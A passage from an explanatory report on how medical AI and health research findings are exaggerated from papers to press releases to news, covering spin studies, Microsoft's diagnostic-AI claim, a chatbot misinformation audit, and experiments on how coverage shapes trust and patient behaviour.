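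Press officers and reporters rely heavily on abstracts, so they may never see a disappointing result that the abstract leaves out. A paper's recommendation to use a model in clinics also seems newsworthy, even when nobody has tried the model outside the hospital that supplied its data.

Some of Yuan and Tan's other measures are less convincing. They counted qualifiers such as "might" and "very" as subtle spin and found them in 48% of abstracts, but "might" usually weakens a claim. They also found strong statements such as "clearly shows" in the main text of 71% of papers, though some of those results may have been clear. One reviewer collected the data, and a second checked only uncertain cases. A model without external validation in one paper may have been externally validated in another. The 56% and 24% figures are still worrying, but they don't measure the share of medical AI papers with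 false conclusions.

### From trial to press release to story

In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) compared 70 press releases about randomised trials, issued between December 2009 and March 2010, with the papers they described. They found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the releases. When the abstract contained spin, 93% of the releases did too, compared with 17% when it did not. It made no difference whether a press officer had written the release.

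For 41 of the trials, the team also found news coverage and chose the story that devoted the most words to the study. The story contained spin in all 19 cases where the press release did, and in only a couple where it did not. This suggests that reporters added very little spin of their own, but also removed none.

The team then tested how much the spin mattered by having assessors judge each treatment from one document at a time, without seeing the others. The assessors considered the treatment beneficial in 54% of the trials when they read the papers and in 79% when they read only the press releases. They were not a sample of the public, so this shows how far the documents differed, not what ordinary readers would have believed. Identifying spin is also partly subjective, and the two people coding it agreed only moderately.

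### What the Cardiff group counted

Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 news stories with the original papers. They checked whether each release or story went further than the paper by giving stronger advice, turning a correlation into a cause, or applying results from animals or cells to people. Between 33% and 40% of the releases did so, depending on the type of exaggeration.

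Causal claims are the easiest type to follow. Suppose researchers find that people who use a therapy app sleep better than people who do not. "App use is associated with better sleep" reports the finding. "App use might improve sleep" is a stronger claim, and "app improves sleep" is stronger still. Yet the difference may exist because good sleepers are better at keeping up with an app. The Cardiff group ranked statements on a similar scale and counted any claim stronger than the paper's as exaggeration.

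By that measure, 33% of the relevant releases were exaggerated, as were 81% of the news stories that followed an exaggerated release and 18% of the stories that followed any other release. Both kinds of release led to roughly the same number of stories per release, so about 33 in every 100 stories would follow an exaggerated release, and 27 of those would be exaggerated. Of the other 67 stories, 12 would be exaggerated. The total of 39 matches the share that the group observed directly. Of those 39 stories, 27 (about 69%) would follow an exaggerated release.

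About 12 of the 39 exaggerated stories came from releases that stuck to the paper, so the exaggeration in a sizeable minority of stories can be attributed to newsrooms. Reporters also toned down some claims, as about six of the 33 stories based on exaggerated releases were not exaggerated.

The 69% is the share of exaggerated stories that followed an exaggerated release. The share caused by such releases may be smaller, and an invented, extreme case shows how large the difference could be. Suppose no reporter reads press releases, and 40 of 100 papers have a finding that is easy to exaggerate. Press officers exaggerate nine in ten of those findings and one in ten of the rest. Reporters read the papers themselves and independently exaggerate at the same rates. Stories will then exaggerate 79% of the time when the release did and 16% of the time when it did not. Those figures are very close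 to the real ones, yet in this case correcting every press release would not change any of the stories.

Reporters often reuse quotes and facts from press releases, so the releases probably cause a good part of the exaggeration in news coverage. To find out how much, researchers have to alter releases before journalists see them, as some later trials did.

### Did the findings hold up?

The Cardiff group has repeated the study twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from prominent journals, including the *Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, drawn from the same 20 universities as the original study. The results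 for causal claims changed very little.

| Study | Source of releases | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after such a release | Stories that exaggerated after other releases | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues | Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Sumner and colleagues | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 66% | 49% |
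| Bratton and colleagues | Universities, 2014 and 2015 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

The results for advice did not replicate in the later university sample, where 49% of stories exaggerated advice when the release had done so and 60% did when it had not. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice caused this. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a sensible warning against eating too much, the coders had to record exaggerated advice.

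If press officers exaggerate to win coverage, the last two columns suggest they gain little. None of the three studies found that exaggerated causal claims attracted significantly more coverage, and journal releases with exaggerated advice attracted less (34% against 53%). Caveats did not seem to deter journalists either, although only about one release in seven had any.

Exaggeration may still increase news coverage. All three differences for causal claims lean towards more coverage, and the data in the first study were compatible with anything from nine percentage points less coverage to 22 points more. A Dutch study by Schat and colleagues, as described by Bratton and colleagues, found that newspapers were 1.5 times as likely to pick up exaggerated releases. Press officers may also exaggerate different findings from the ones they report plainly, so the two groups of releases are not fully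 comparable. The safest conclusion is that a university can get its research into the news without exaggerating.

These studies also offer little evidence about the exaggeration AI research is most prone to, treating a score on written cases as success with patients, because the Cardiff coders were not looking for it.

### "Four times" better than doctors

On June 30, 2025, Microsoft announced that an AI system had diagnosed difficult cases more than four times as accurately as a group of experienced physicians. The system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One challenges the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests.

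*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind the claim. The doctor or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions and order tests. A separate AI with access to the full case file replies. At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO got 85.5% of the cases right, while the doctors averaged 19.9%.

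Much of that gap comes from the choice of cases. All 304 came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects cases for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone without one. The ratio also depends on the cases being this hard, because no system can be four times as accurate as doctors who are right more than a quarter of the time.

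The 21 doctors were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who might normally refer such patients to a specialist. The researchers told them not to use search engines, chatbots or other online sources of medical information. This was reasonable because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But doctors in a clinic can look things up and ask a colleague, so the 19.9% doesn't measure how well they diagnose patients in practice.

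Microsoft's 85.5% covers all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent. This difference did not inflate Microsoft's result, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

The claim began to change within the paper. Nori and colleagues compare MAI-DxO with "generalist physicians" in the abstract, but write of "surpassing experienced physicians by 4x on accuracy" in the introduction. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the company's announcement, used the introduction's description, called the doctors "these experts" and did not mention that all of them were generalists.

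The announcement also changed the claim about cost. King and Nori opened with the 85% figure and added that MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. But at the setting that scored 85.5%, its tests cost an average of $7,184 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. A cheaper setting scored 79.9% at about $2,400. MAI-DxO could therefore beat these doctors on both accuracy and cost, but not at the setting that scored 85.5%. The paper's abstract reported the two settings separately.

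Microsoft did disclose the main limits. King and Nori described AI as a complement to doctors and acknowledged near the end of the announcement that the doctors had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, and that the system still needed testing on everyday illnesses. A reporter who read to the end had enough information to write a careful story.

Some reporters mentioned the limits. Medical Economics (2025) included both, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked "Is it right?" and listed the kinds of help that the doctors had to do without. The headline of Mikhail's (2025) article in *Fortune* was "Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times more accurately ...". It kept the words "claims" and "complex" but compared the tool with doctors in general. Mikhail also wrote, incorrectly, that the system was trained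 using the standard medical licensing exam. The error came from the newsroom, since King and Nori had mentioned the exam only as an older kind of test that they wanted to improve on.

Both accounts explain part of this case. Microsoft supplied the number and the unusual comparison that made it so large. But the outlets all covered the same announcement and differed in how many of its caveats they reported.

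### From "problematic" to "wrong"

Claims about AI's failures can grow in the same way. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, by Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues, appeared in the journal BMJ Open in April 2026. The team asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 30% of the answers "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic", just under half in total.

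The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defined a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The experts also considered false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, so an answer could cause concern without containing a false sentence.

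Tiller and colleagues also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. One asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for cancer, which assumes that some are. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, and some patients do ask such questions, but the result is not an error rate for ordinary health questions. Half the questions were open-ended, and these produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, so a different mix would have changed the headline figure.

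The chatbots were already old when the study came out. The team tested them in February 2025, and *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2 among the versions tested.

The first changes came in the press release. BMJ Group kept "problematic" in the title and included the researchers' warning that adversarial questions may have overstated the problem. But its opening sentence described a substantial amount of the chatbots' information as "inaccurate and incomplete", which does not mean the same thing as "problematic".

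The release also seems to contain two mistakes. It reported that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, but a later article by Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, gives 58% as the share that were either somewhat or highly problematic. Eickhoff's description fits the abstract much better, since Grok gave only modestly more highly problematic answers than chance would produce. The release also stated that the answers came with "few caveats or disclaimers". *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports that 179 of the 250 answers included a caveat or disclaimer recommending a health professional or other medical expert.

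News outlets then replaced "problematic" with plainer words. Holyrood's headline, *Chatbots give dodgy health advice half of the time*, is loose but not far from the definition. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, went further in *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Its first sentence reported that half of the answers were inaccurate and incomplete. This combined two separate claims from the press release, which had described half of the answers as problematic and "a substantial amount" of the information as inaccurate and incomplete.

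A *Washington Post* story overstated some of the study's findings and understated others. Cha, in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, reported that just over 50% of answers were "correct", although the experts had rated them only as non-problematic. The story, which also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), described the study as a real-world test and explained only much further down that the questions were adversarial. Cha also wrote that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, which made the chatbots look safer than the study had found. The worst category contained 49 of all 250 answers, which is one in five of the total but two in five of the problematic ones.

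The word "wrong" reached a headline in Eickhoff (2026), *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*. The article is careful. Eickhoff explains that the researchers used questions designed to mislead, that neutral wording would probably produce fewer errors, and that the team tested free versions from early 2025. He also argues that the study's conditions reflect how people really use chatbots, which is debatable. But The New Daily and other sites ran the article under the same headline, and people who read only the headline would have missed all this and believed that a chatbot's answer to any health question is as likely to be wrong as right.

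A short summary can keep the study's own category. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), an *Irish Times* column, reported in its summary line that a fifth of the answers in the test were "highly problematic". That line is about as long as the other headline and at least as alarming.

The present tense in "are wrong" also overstated the finding, because newer chatbots seem to do better. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested models including GPT-5 on 11 vaccine myths, and every model consistently rejected them. This was an easy test, however, because vaccines were among the subjects chatbots handled best in the audit. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5, answered questions about a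 wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers, all from two of the chatbots, contained something inaccurate or misleading, and the researchers judged none of them potentially harmful. Neither study used the audit's questions, so they cannot show how much the rate has fallen, but they make "half" hard to defend as a description of current chatbots.

Like the coverage of ChatGPT Health's under-triage figure, this overstatement would push readers towards undertrust. It is also weaker evidence than the Microsoft case that overstatement starts before news coverage. The press release's opening sentence contributed, but the clearest change, from "problematic" to "wrong", came in a news headline that was less accurate than the article below it.

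### Announcements with no paper behind them

The older studies would have missed the Microsoft case. Yavchitz and colleagues included only press releases about published trials, and the Cardiff group included only releases from universities or journals about peer-reviewed papers. Microsoft is a company, and it announced its result alongside a preprint, a paper not yet peer-reviewed.

A preprint at least gives researchers something to compare the announcement with, but it is an imperfect baseline. King and Nori co-wrote both the paper and the announcement, so any enthusiasm they share will appear in both texts and won't count as exaggeration when the two are compared. The paper can also change after the news coverage. One version of Microsoft's preprint is dated September 1, 2025, two months after the headlines.

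When a company publishes no paper, as with OpenAI's figure for emergencies, the Cardiff method can't be used because there is nothing to compare the announcement with. A university that issues an excitable press release about a careful paper will therefore score badly, while a company that issues the same press release without a paper will not appear in the results.

This gap matters more for AI than for most health research. In the British study that Nielsen cites, most articles about AI focused on industry products and announcements. If health coverage is similar, the Cardiff figures cover only some AI health stories, and perhaps the most carefully checked ones. University press officers usually need a scientist's approval to issue a release, and other scientists can read the paper and complain.

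Researchers could include company announcements by changing what they record. For each claim, they could note whether the company released a peer-reviewed paper, a preprint, a technical report or nothing, and whether the announcement identified the test cases and the comparison group. They could then check how often reporters told readers that the evidence was not public.

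## Does coverage change what readers believe?

The best evidence that overstated health news changes readers' beliefs comes from stories about drugs. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, gave 900 people either a real news story that contained spin or a rewritten version without it. Those who read the original stories rated the drugs' expected benefit about two points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Experiments on AI have mostly tested short descriptions or lists of facts instead of news stories, and their results are less consistent.

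### Drug stories with and without spin

The team ran three trials of 300 people each, one for each kind of research the stories covered. Each trial used ten stories. The researchers removed the names of outlets and journalists and gave the drugs invented names so that participants wouldn't already have an opinion of them. Each participant read one story and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

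| Research behind the stories | Average rating, original story | Average rating, rewritten story | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early human studies without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Readers of the original stories were about as hopeful about drugs tested in animals or cells as about drugs tested in randomised trials. The team did not design its three trials for this comparison, and each used stories about different drugs, but the similar ratings suggest that readers paid little attention to the type of study. The rewritten stories did not bring readers' hopes in line with the evidence either. When a story about animal or laboratory research lacked a warning, the team added standard text, which included the fact that less than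 1% of drugs tested this way win approval for patients. Readers of the rewritten stories still gave those drugs an average of 5.8 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with less than 1%, even though the scale doesn't measure probability exactly.

The participants differed from typical news readers. The team emailed 80,763 members of Inspire, an American online community for patients and caregivers, and about 1% completed the study. More than 80% of the participants were women, most were over 50, and more than half said they relied on health news to make decisions about their health. Because the team randomly assigned the version each person read, the low response doesn't undermine the comparison between versions, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain for people who only glance at health news.

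The trials also used unusual stories. The team looked for spin in coverage of the studies that had attracted the most attention, and when several stories about one study contained spin, it chose the one with the most. The trials therefore show how heavy spin can affect readers, and an average story would probably affect them less.

The researchers also changed two things at once when they rewrote the stories, deleting spin and adding warnings to all 30, such as a sentence saying that larger studies were needed. The trials therefore can't show whether a lower rating came from removing a word like "breakthrough" or from adding a warning. Editors would want to know, since cutting a word is easier than finding room for a paragraph on study design. Still, the trials show that the way a journalist writes up a study can change what readers believe about a treatment.

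### What a short description does

The drug names in those stories were invented, so readers had never heard of them. Most people already have some opinion of AI, and anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, so a story about one might have less effect on what they believe.

A one- or two-sentence introduction can affect how people judge a chatbot they are about to use. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) tested this with a mental health support chatbot in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They told each participant one of three things at random: that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their wellbeing, or that it would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part, and each talked to the chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether to recommend it to a friend.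 About half used a chatbot built on GPT-3, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a much older, rule-based chatbot.

All the GPT-3 users had the same chatbot, but their trust in it depended on the introduction. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' supplementary data, average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.13 among people who expected a caring chatbot, 4.59 among those who expected no motives and 3.81 among those who expected deception. The caring introduction also raised ratings of the chatbot's mental health advice to 4.52, compared with about 3.6 in the other two groups. The introduction made no detectable difference with ELIZA, which most users found repetitive and nonsensical, and average trust was around 2 in every group. Praise may help more when a chatbot writes plausibly.

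The paper's abstract emphasises a different comparison, between people who *perceived* the chatbot as caring and people who did not. For GPT-3, that gap is much wider, with average trust of 5.17 among those who perceived a caring motive and 2.38 among those who perceived a manipulative one. But the researchers did not control what people perceived, so only the comparison between the assigned introductions shows the introductions' effect. Someone who had a frustrating conversation, for example, might have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative, and the conversation would then have caused both the perception and the low trust.

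Unlike news coverage, those introductions concerned the chatbot's motives rather than its accuracy. Participants also read them just before using the chatbot, while a news reader may not open the app for weeks. The study did not compare trust with the quality of the advice, so its results cannot show which group trusted the chatbot the right amount.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes two further experiments, in which 369 and 100 people solved word puzzles. The researchers falsely told some of them that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them. These participants expected to do better, and in the second experiment they rated their performance more highly, although their error rate did not change significantly. Since no AI was helping them, any trust they had in its help was overtrust.

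Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to raise some people's expectations of an AI and lower others'. In a laboratory study of 66 people doing a letter-recognition task, some participants read that the AI was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. Others read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with the AI than without it. An online study with 95 people produced the same result.

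If health news worked this way, critical stories would do little to correct the effect of admiring ones. But recognising letters is a trivial task, and samples this small could miss a modest effect. The evidence from the mental health study is mixed. The warning about deception seems to have lowered trust in GPT-3, but only 44% of the people who received it believed it, compared with 88% of those given the caring introduction.

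### Warnings about LLMs

Longer warnings seem to work better than a line or two of criticism. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran an experiment with 500 American adults. Most participants first went through a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, each with a bad answer to a health question and an explanation of what was wrong with it. A comparison group saw only the standard small-print disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

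People who had read the cards trusted LLMs less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 in the other group. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Some participants also received cards explaining how LLMs work, for instance that they generate text by probability. These explanations lowered trust slightly further, but the difference could easily have been chance. News stories rarely explain how LLMs generate text, and this result is only weak evidence that doing so would change readers' trust.

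The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM for health; confidence was about 3.9 out of 5 with or without them. The experiment also can't show that the cards improved calibration, because the researchers measured trust but not how often the LLM was right. If trust was already too low for some tasks, the cards made the problem worse. Some of the drop in trust may also have come from participants guessing, after reading about risks, that the researchers wanted them to report less trust.

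After reading the cards, people became less inclined to prefer an LLM to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis, but they still preferred it for emotional companionship. Someone who wants company may find a warning about wrong answers irrelevant, so news stories about chatbots inventing facts might do little to change how people feel about a chatbot they confide in.

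### Human-like wording

The newsroom account includes criticism of stories that present AI as a doctor. A small Chinese experiment tested this wording. In *The effects of anthropomorphic framing on senior news consumers’ attitudes towards health*, Xu and Jiang made one-minute videos based on real news reports about two hospital robots, one for surgery and one for guiding visitors. Each robot had two scripts, one calling it a "mechanical device" with a storage system and the other calling it a "robot doctor" with a brain.

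The researchers analysed the responses of 32 people aged 55 to 89. Each person watched a human-like video about one robot and a machine-like video about the other. Attitudes were slightly more positive after the human-like version, with an average score of 17.97 compared with 17.16.

The difference is about a fifth of the usual spread in scores between people, which is too small for a sample of 32 to measure precisely. A researcher also asked the questions aloud and wrote down the answers, which may have encouraged polite replies. If the effect is real, it came entirely from the wording, because the robots' abilities were the same in both scripts. Xu and Jiang regard human-like wording as a promising way to help older people accept AI. But such wording would raise acceptance without telling people anything new about how well the AI performs, which is a reason to avoid it if the goal is well-calibrated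 trust.

### Claims about accuracy

Readers also respond to information about how well a tool works. In their survey experiment, Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash, where an AI would examine a photograph and suggest a diagnosis. Each person chose between two possible visits six times and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. Six features of the visits varied at random, including how the AI's performance compared with a doctor's.

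Performance had the largest effect. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points and FDA approval added 11.1. Trust followed a similar pattern. Bracic and colleagues describe better-than-specialist performance as nearly three times as important as FDA approval, but this depends on an unusually low starting point, since few companies would sell, and few reporters would praise, an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Compared with an AI that performed about the same as a general practitioner, one that was better than a specialist added 13.4 points, only slightly more than FDA approval did.

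Even so, a headline like "AI beats specialists" makes the kind of claim that influenced survey respondents most. Respondents had to take the claim as true, and most news readers can't check it either. If the claim is based on written cases, as Microsoft's was, readers may assume it also holds in a clinic. A comparison with doctors therefore needs to specify the task and the kind of doctors. "Better on rare, difficult cases than generalists working without reference books" is clumsy, but it would give a patient with a rash much less reason to trust the tool.

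People also didn't seem to hold missing information against a tool. Respondents preferred an AI trained on data representative of the US population to one whose training data the survey did not describe. But they treated an AI trained mostly on data from wealthy white men no differently from one with undescribed data. A company or reporter can therefore gain some trust by mentioning a strength in the training data, and may lose none by leaving out a weakness.

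The survey probably exaggerates how much such facts matter in everyday life. Respondents saw them side by side in a table, with little else to consider. Someone reading the news on a train may remember only that AI is good at identifying rashes.

### Real news excerpts about medical AI

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of real AI news. In spring 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani randomly assigned 1,491 members of a nationally representative panel run by the University of Southern California to read short excerpts from news and science websites about either advances in AI or other scientific advances. The AI group's medical excerpt described an algorithm that detects precancerous changes in images of the cervix. The other group read about an mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer that had not yet reached human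 trials.

Readers trusted the AI advance slightly less than the cancer treatment, by 0.23 standard deviations. The gaps were much larger for the excerpts about language and dating. The medical result fits poorly with the view that people are especially ready to believe good news about AI. The AI excerpt made a strong claim, describing a tool with "the potential to revolutionize cervical cancer screening". Yet *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025) reports average trust of 3.18 out of 5 among 713 people who read it and had also answered an earlier survey.

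This experiment can't show whether the AI excerpt raised or lowered trust, because nobody rated the AI tool without reading the excerpt first. Average trust in the algorithm might have been 2.5 beforehand, in which case the excerpt raised it considerably. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary by the same researchers, concludes that people "still tend to mistrust AI when they read about it", but that is true only in comparison with other kinds of science. The two medical excerpts also differed in more than AI. One was about a screening test and the other about a treatment, and a reader could prefer the treatment for reasons unrelated to AI.

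### Hearing about AI and using it

If the experience account is right, using a chatbot should increase trust more than hearing about one. Sobolev and Sleboda's main analysis, which covers 10,035 members of the USC panel in 2024, appears to allow that comparison. Only 15.1% of them trusted AI to give a health diagnosis at least as much as they trusted a human expert. Compared with people who had not heard of tools like ChatGPT or were unsure, the odds of this were 74% higher among people who had heard of them and 90% higher among people who had used them.

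These percentages refer to odds, so the differences in trust are smaller than they sound. If 10% of people who had never heard of such tools trusted AI diagnosis this much, the figures would imply that about 16% of those who had heard of them and 17% of those who had used them did too. The difference between the two associations is well within the margin of error, although Sobolev and Sleboda call the association with use stronger. Taken at face value, their result suggests that most of the extra trust comes with having heard of the tools, and that using them adds little.

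As with KFF's poll, neither association shows a cause, since people who like new technology may be more likely to hear of ChatGPT, to try it and to trust AI with a diagnosis. People may also have heard about the tools from a colleague or an advertisement, so having heard of them is a poor measure of exposure to news coverage. Among the 713 people who rated the cervical screening tool, those who had used an LLM trusted it slightly more, while those who had only heard of LLMs did not. This fits the explanation based on experience better, but it is also only an association.

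A more recent experiment suggests that people judge health advice partly by whether it sounds right, whatever its source. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults written conversations in which a fictional patient received advice. The supposed source was chosen at random from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the advice on diet and chest pain at an average of 3.53 when it came from the human nurse. The AI nurse's medical label gave it no advantage over ChatGPT, a general chatbot, with averages of 3.13 and 3.21 respectively.

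Whether advice matched people's expectations mattered about as much as the human nurse did. Advice that matched scored 3.46, compared with 3.12 for advice that was surprising but accurate. The gap was wider for chest pain (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20 points). In the surprising version of the chest pain case, the advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Doubting that advice is understandable because being wrong about a heart attack is so dangerous, but the advice was correct, so doubting it was undertrust. Whether the news has taught readers that chatbots are brilliant or unreliable, they may still doubt one that contradicts them and believe one that agrees with them.

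The experiment gives only limited support to the experience account. People with more experience of generative AI rated ChatGPT and the AI nurse as more competent, but they also tended to rate the human nurse higher, so they may be more generous raters. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to identify the source correctly, so the labels probably mattered more in the experiment than they would to someone skimming a page.

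### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to read real news about a consumer AI health tool and then measured whether their trust matched its performance. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could draw stories about one chatbot at random from recent coverage, so that the sample would not consist of the worst examples, and prepare four versions of each:

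- the original story
- the story with any spin removed
- the original with warnings added
- the story with both changes

These versions would separate the two changes that Boutron and colleagues made together. A fifth group would read something unrelated, which would show how much people trust the chatbot when they haven't read the story.

Everyone would then see the same real answers from the current version of the chatbot and estimate the chance that each was right. Physicians would already have judged which answers were correct, without knowing their source. The researchers could compare participants' average confidence with the share of correct answers, and check whether participants were more confident in the correct ones. The invented results below, for a chatbot that gets 14 of 20 answers right (70%), show why both measurements are necessary.

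| Story | Average confidence in correct answers | Average confidence in wrong answers | Average confidence overall | Overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 78% | 85% | 15 points |
| General warning added | 73% | 63% | 70% | None on average |
| Specific warning about where the chatbot fails | 79% | 49% | 70% | None on average |

Both warnings in this example remove overtrust on average, but the general one makes people doubt good and bad answers equally. Only the specific warning makes people much better at telling good answers from bad ones.

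The researchers could test the experience account in the same trial by letting a random half of each group use the chatbot for a week before rating the answers. If the stories affected only people who had not used it, news coverage would matter mainly for first impressions. If the stories affected both halves equally, experience would not be correcting what people had read. The researchers could also repeat the ratings a month later to see whether the effect of a single story lasts, which none of these experiments has tested.

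## Does health news change what patients do?

Health news can change what patients do, at least for a while. Statins lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks. In late 2013 and early 2014, the British media debated whether their side effects outweighed their benefits for people at lower risk. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (Matthews, Herrett and colleagues, 2016) estimates that about 219,000 more people than expected stopped taking statins in the six months after the debate peaked.

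Experiments on belief can't show how much health news changes what patients do, because participants only rate a treatment and never decide whether to take it. The evidence on behaviour comes mostly from natural experiments, in which researchers study an event they did not arrange. The best-known ones concern drugs and medical tests, so they apply to AI health tools only by analogy.

### Statins

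Matthews and colleagues used an interrupted time series. In this design, researchers record an outcome at regular intervals, fit a trend to the period before an event, and extend it past the event to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They then check whether the later figures shift abruptly from that trend or start changing at a different rate. The design accounts for trends already under way and for traits, such as smoking habits, that change little from month to month. It can't rule out another cause that arose at the same time or show who saw the news.

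The study used monthly records from general practices covering about 7% of the UK population. It counted patients as having stopped if they received no new prescription within 28 days of the last one running out. After the period of heavy coverage, the odds of stopping were 11% higher than the earlier trend predicted among people with no history of cardiovascular disease, and 12% higher among people with one. In the first group, about 8% of prescriptions lapsed over the whole study, so an 11% rise in the odds means about eight more lapses per 1,000 prescriptions. The increase disappeared after six months.

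To look for other causes, the researchers ran the same analysis on glaucoma drugs, which people also take for years to prevent harm, and found no change. They then repeated the analysis as if the coverage had happened a year earlier and also found none. These checks make a general shift in prescribing an unlikely explanation, but something that affected only statins could still be responsible. The debate began with two articles in the *BMJ*, a journal that doctors read, so some GPs may have changed their advice because of those articles rather than newspaper coverage.

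The coverage did not seem to put people off starting statins, but the researchers may have missed some who were put off. They counted people without cardiovascular disease as eligible to start only if their GP had recorded a high risk score, and GPs recorded fewer scores after the coverage. Patients who had become wary of statins may have avoided the assessment and so been left out of the count.

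Matthews and colleagues estimate that, if the coverage caused patients to stop taking statins, it will lead to between about 2,200 and 6,400 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years. The range is wide because nobody knows how many people started taking them again. Much of this harm would have come from undertrust. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, a 2026 analysis of blinded trials, describes as misleading the claims from 2012 and 2013 that statins cause side effects in about a fifth of patients.

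Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2015), in *Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence and increase myocardial infarction*, followed 674,900 people in Denmark who started statins between 1995 and 2010 and checked whether they collected a second prescription within six months. They also graded 1,931 news stories about statins as negative, neutral or positive, and weighted each story by the size of its audience. This let them estimate how much coverage had been available to each person, based on when they started treatment and where they lived.

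The odds of stopping early were 9% higher for each negative story that reached the equivalent of the whole country, and 8% lower for each positive story with that reach. About 14% of the patients stopped early, so one negative story on that scale would mean about one more patient in every 100 stopping early.

One of the study's own checks complicates this result. Negative stories about statins were also associated with stopping blood pressure drugs early, and that association was, if anything, stronger (15% higher odds). Bad news about one heart drug may put people off others, or something Nielsen and Nordestgaard did not measure may have made people give up several kinds of pill when negative stories appeared. They found no such association for insulin, which is much riskier to stop. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation, although the paper's title states two causal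 claims as fact.

### Angelina Jolie's article

On May 14, 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had chosen to have both breasts removed as a precaution because she carried a *BRCA1* gene variant that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter*, examined insurance claims for 9.5 million American women. Daily BRCA tests rose from 0.71 per 100,000 women in the 15 working days before the article to 1.13 in the 15 working days after it. The rate barely changed over the same weeks of 2012, and after subtracting that small change, Desai and Jena estimated the increase at 64%.

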